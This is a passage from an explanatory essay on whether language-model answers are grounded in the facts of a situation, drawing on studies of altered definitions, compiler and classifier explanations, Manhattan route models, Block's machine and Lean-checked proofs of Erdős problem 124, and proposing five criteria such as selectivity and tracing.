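These objections weaken the claim that no human would make such mistakes. They don't affect the narrower finding that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

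Familiarity with a definition can even keep a model from noticing an error in it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test of whether models could spot altered definitions. One correct definition concerned spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version left out those four words. A reasoning model supplied the missing condition itself and accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. The paper acknowledges that people would also struggle with such subtle changes. In some cases, the reasoning text mentioned the flaw but the model still accepted the definition, much as models sometimes mention missing information and then answer anyway.

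### Right actions with wrong reasons, and the reverse

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared a model's explanations with the physical results of its actions. The model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, had two tasks. In one, it gave hints to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, to make software run faster. In the other, it adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier. At each step, the model had to explain the problem and choose an action, and then it received new measurements.

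| | Compiler | Classifier training |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could observe | A few indirect hardware measures | Errors, gradients and accuracy |
| Available actions | 12 | 24 |
| Action improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Explanation matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |
| Difference | +31 points | −30 points |

In one compiler test, the model explained its change as a way to reduce cache misses, which occur when data is not in the processor's fast memory. The program ran faster, by at most 1.3%, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so something else caused the speedup. In the classifier task, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made training unstable. It then limited the size of the gradients, but the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

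The difference between the tasks is 31 − (−30) = 61 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 33 to 91, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Chacón Sartori suggests that general rules learned in training guided the compiler actions, while direct measurements made the classifier easy to diagnose. But the tasks also differed in their number of options and the reliability of the available advice, so the cause is uncertain too. The measure of explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points, and an appendix reports much lower success rates for compiler actions, 33% when the model could consult five earlier steps and 20% when it could consult ten.

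Chacón Sartori calls the pattern a "Coherence Paradox" in which coherence and grounding can move in opposite directions. The experiment can't show that because it didn't measure coherence. Chacón Sartori assumed that the required response format made every explanation coherent, which left no variation in coherence to compare with grounding. The results do show that actions can succeed even when their explanations are wrong. In the compiler task, at least 72 − 41 = 31% of the actions worked although the explanation didn't match the measurements.

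The paper's most useful proposal is that a correct explanation must also be the basis of the action. A student who guesses the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation doesn't know the answer. By the same standard, a model understands only if its reasoning is coherent, its explanation matches the facts, and it acts because of that explanation.

A failed action doesn't prove that the model didn't base it on the diagnosis, though. A doctor may choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis, and the treatment may still fail. Limiting the gradients is a natural response to unstable ones, so the model may have chosen it for that reason. One could test this by telling the model that the gradients were steady and leaving the other measurements unchanged. If the model still limited them, it didn't base the choice on the diagnosis.

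### Good directions and a false map

Models that gave nearly perfect directions showed a weakness when circumstances changed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest paths and found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. Another learned from random walks.

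The researchers then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, as a road closure might, and counted how many complete routes were still valid:

| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Model trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Checking one turn at a time would have missed this, because nearly all of each model's turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why that standard is weak. Players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

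They also reconstructed the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across the city. Random mistakes alone didn't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

A model can contain an accurate map even when its outputs imply a false one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the encoded position from one intersection to another, the model's next turn usually fitted the new position, so the model was using the map.

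Its errors came from losing track of its position. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised success on a severe detour test from 63% to 72%. In the shortest-path model, only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard of accuracy, and the model completed none of those detours.

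Vafa and colleagues' tests therefore correctly showed that the routes were fragile, but their conclusion about the random-walk model's map was too strong. That model closely parallels the reply about the train. It had good general knowledge of Manhattan but sometimes lost the connection between that knowledge and the current ride.

### Five criteria

These experiments and the earlier ones suggest five criteria for judging whether an answer is grounded.

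*Selectivity* requires the answer to change when the deciding fact changes and to stay the same when only an irrelevant fact changes, as in the paired questions about the car wash. The advice fails this test if it is the same for a meeting at 11:00 and one at 15:00, or if it changes because the meeting is with lawyers instead of auditors. Testing selectivity takes more than one answer, and the tester has to choose which facts to vary. For example, the shortest-path model would have seemed excellent if it had never been tested with detours.

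To pass the *re-identification* test, a model must be able to pick out the same thing again in different words and accept a correction. Its advice fails the test if "the earlier train" is the 7:42 in one message and the 8:15 in another, or if the user corrects the train and the model keeps the old arrival time. The test's weakness is that a model can invent a referent and then stick to it. When asked which train it meant, it might answer "the 7:30" every time, even though no such train exists.

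To pass the *disclosure* test, a reply must clearly state any assumption that would change the answer if it were false. A reply fails if it gives one dose for a dog of unknown weight without stating the weight it assumes. In practice, it also fails if it lists that weight among thirty trivial conditions. But stating an assumption is easy, and a standard disclaimer is not evidence of how the model arrived at the answer.

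*Tracing* requires each claim about the situation to lead back to evidence about that situation, such as the user's message or a current calendar entry. Advice for Thursday fails if it relies on the Sunday timetable. But evidence can be wrong, and a strict rule also rejects some correct answers. Floridi and colleagues count good programming advice as a failure when the model draws it from general knowledge instead of the documents it was supposed to use. That rule makes sense for a company assistant that must follow the manual, but it is too strict as a general test.

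The most demanding criterion is *agreement under change*. The explanation should lead to a prediction about an unfamiliar case, and the model should act as predicted when the case arises. The explanation about cache misses fails because the number of misses never fell.

A test can easily fail to tell grounding from coherence, because a wrong explanation may predict the same result as the right one. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied a small model playing games without instructions. In one game, the player has to make a key match a figure at the goal, and stepping on a white plus turns the key. The model's text described the plus as something it had collected. The model then walked to the goal, which would open under either explanation because the key already matched. The statement that "the plus was NEVER collected" appeared in the model's output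 only later.

In 9 of 18 recordings, human players turned the key again before entering the goal, which took extra moves but let them see again what the plus did. The model did the same in one of four comparable plays. Further training made the model check its rules much more often, but the extra checking meant it completed fewer new levels in the same time.

### The train example

The table applies the criteria to the original reply about the train and to the advice at the end of the repaired exchange:

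| Criterion | "The earlier train is the better choice" | "Take the 7:42" |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The same for a meeting at 11:00, at 15:00 or by video | Replaced the 8:15 when the user mentioned the 20-minute walk |
| Re-identification | No settled train to return to | Both parties have named the train and its arrival time |
| Disclosure | Omits that the meeting must still be in person and on the same day | Omits that the train must be running today |
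| Tracing | General facts about trains, but none about this meeting | Every time comes from the user |
| Agreement under change | "Leaves time for delays" favours an early train in every case | The walk explains the choice, so a quicker way to the office should matter |

The original reply fails all five tests. The final advice does much better, but only one change in the exchange tests its selectivity. The earlier advice to take the 8:15 depended on the start time and the timetable but not on the distance to the office, so an answer can be grounded in some relevant facts and not in others.

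A further question would test the explanation by adding that a colleague has offered to drive the user from the station, which takes three minutes. The 8:15 would then get the user to the office at 9:36, nine minutes before the meeting. If the model chose the 7:42 because of the 20-minute walk, it should reconsider. It might still recommend the 7:42 as a precaution, but it would need to give a different reason.

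### Luck, old advice and fiction

The original reply about the train could have been right by luck. If so, the model would have given the same advice for a meeting at 15:00, which testing for selectivity would reveal but checking the answer against the facts would not. Some of the successful compiler changes may have been lucky in a different way, because the model may have chosen the action using sound general rules but explained it wrongly.

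An answer is grounded in a situation at a particular time. Suppose that yesterday the model checked the calendar, found a 9:45 start and recommended the 7:42. Overnight, the organiser moved the meeting to 14:00. Yesterday's advice met every criterion when the model gave it, but it is now bad. If the model repeats it this morning without checking again, the new start time has no influence on the answer, so the repeated advice fails selectivity. Tracing would catch the problem only if somebody checked the date of the evidence.

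Grounding also applies to fiction, where the relevant situation is what the stories contain. Sherlock Holmes never existed, but "He lives at 221B Baker Street" is still the right answer to a question about where he lives. If a novelist gives a model a draft and asks whether the heroine can catch the 8:15, the answer should come from the draft and change when the draft changes. Real timetables matter only if the novelist wants the book to match them. When someone asks for a new story, the output may have nothing to depend on except the request. Grounding is then the wrong standard, and coherence is a much better one, as long as nobody presents the story as fact.

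### Testimony and Block's machine

A person who has never seen the office or the timetable can still give grounded advice. Suppose the user's partner stays at home and learns the start time from a phone call with the organiser and the train times from a friend. If the meeting had moved to 15:00, the organiser would have told the partner, and the advice would have been different. People learn most of what they know about distant places this way, so a test that required direct observation would rule out much ordinary knowledge.

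Testimony can also break the connection. If the friend guessed the train times, the partner's advice can be traced to what the friend said but doesn't depend on when the trains run. The same applies to a model that relies on figures the user guessed. Agreement from a second source would help only if that source reached its answer independently of the first, unlike the witnesses who copied one another.

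In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and outputs the next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for a conversation that matches the whole exchange so far. The result reads like a conversation with an intelligent person, but Block concluded that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster.

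Nobody could build such a machine in practice. If every word of a 1,000-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the machine is possible in principle, so it is a good test of the criteria.

Block's machine can recommend the 7:42 train if the user types that the meeting is at 9:45, and the 8:15 if the user types 10:15. It can name the train again, state assumptions and use the figures it received. Its explanations, predictions and choices also agree, because the programmers stored only sensible conversations. It has stored replies to every change the user can describe within the hour, so no conversation of that length would expose it.

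The machine's advice is grounded in the general sense, because it depends on the facts that the user supplies. Yet few people would say that the machine understands trains. The five criteria can therefore show that an output is connected to a situation without showing that anything understands the situation.

The machine does fail the requirement that the explanation be the basis of the action. The advice and the reason for it are two lines in the same stored conversation, and neither helps produce the other. Only examining the machine's workings could reveal this. When Beckmann and colleagues changed one position encoded in a model, the model's next turn changed to suit the new place. Block's list has no such position to change. A model that has memorised the answers to a test resembles the machine on a very small scale, but new questions can reveal the memorisation.

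### A valid proof of another problem

Machine-checked mathematics provides a real hard case. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small program can check step by step. The Lean reference manual states that the check is meaningful only if one believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a website of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the online discussion Nguyễn started, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement before anyone got too excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier version, from two 1997 collections. Its proof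 appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, from a 1996 paper.

In Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that Erdős had left out a key condition, so the easier version followed from a known result. Boris Alexeev of Harmonic believed that the formal statement was faithful to the one on the website. Tao and Alexeev could both be right, because the website's version differed from the one in the original paper. "Problem 124" could refer to either version, and the Lean check could not settle which one a reader had in mind.

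The problem became more common as AI systems produced more proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post estimates that about 38 of 290 Lean files don't state the main theorem of their paper. One of the papers offers a written proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and this isn't evidence against the written proof, but readers can't count the Lean check as support for the main theorem.

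Even if a formal theorem matches the written one, the two proofs may use different arguments. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. If the formal statement is faithful to the written theorem, a successful check establishes the theorem whatever argument the Lean code uses, but it doesn't establish that a different written argument is correct.

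In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture in Lean, and it passed every check. The conjecture is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. A condition such as (p + q) − n = 0 is therefore true of the primes 3 and 3 for every even n from 6 upwards, although 3 + 3 equals n only when n is 6.

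In each case, Lean strictly tests whether the proof establishes the formal statement, since it would reject a proof with even one invalid step. But the check would still succeed if the intended problem changed and the formal statement stayed the same, so someone who understands the intended problem has to compare the two. Epoch AI did this for a benchmark of open problems by having Bloom review every statement that its software had translated into Lean.

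### Which criteria are necessary

Selectivity comes closest to a necessary condition because it restates what grounding means, which is that the answer depends on how things are. But it only has to hold for the alternatives that could realistically arise. A station display with room for only one digit would fail for platform 12, but its "4" is still grounded when the train leaves from platform 4.

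An answer about a particular thing must also have a definite referent. The ability to re-identify that referent is evidence that there is one, but it isn't required. A departure board, for example, refers to a definite train even though it can't answer questions about it. Similarly, the answer must be connected to the situation by some route, but nobody has to be able to retrace it. The partner who heard about the meeting over breakfast may have forgotten who mentioned it.

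An answer can be well grounded without stating its assumptions, as the partner's plain "yes" is. Good advice must state them so that the user can find a mistake.

Agreement among explanation, prediction and action is strong evidence of grounding, especially when it holds after changes the model is unlikely to have encountered before. But grounding doesn't require it. A departure board can be grounded without explaining anything, and Chacón Sartori points out that skilled craftspeople may act well for reasons they can't put into words. Such agreement is more plausibly necessary for the kind of understanding people expect from an adviser who gives reasons.

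Passing any set of tests does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct. A system can track the timetable perfectly for a month and then misread one figure. Tests also cover only the changes someone tried. Inspecting the model's internals can help, as it did with the taxi routes, but most chatbot users can only vary the question.

### What sceptics would still deny

A philosopher who follows Harnad and requires a connection through the senses could accept every result for "Take the 7:42" and agree that the advice depends on the user's facts, but would still say that the words get their meaning from people who have seen trains and waited on platforms. A robot that learned about trains by finding and boarding them might satisfy this philosopher, but a connection to a calendar would not.

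Even the robot may not satisfy people who think that meaning requires an intention to communicate. They can deny that the model advised the user or asserted anything, however reliably its outputs track the timetable. Floridi and colleagues also require lived experience and responsibility for what one asserts. Chacón Sartori worries that a model's explanations may be "pseudo-testimony", which resembles a person's testimony but lacks the beliefs that normally give people a reason to accept it.

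The five criteria can't settle these disagreements because they test only how outputs depend on facts, and Block's machine could pass them all. Meeting the sceptics' requirements, in turn, doesn't guarantee that advice depends on the relevant facts. A human adviser with a body, intentions and a sense of responsibility can still recommend a train without asking when the meeting starts.
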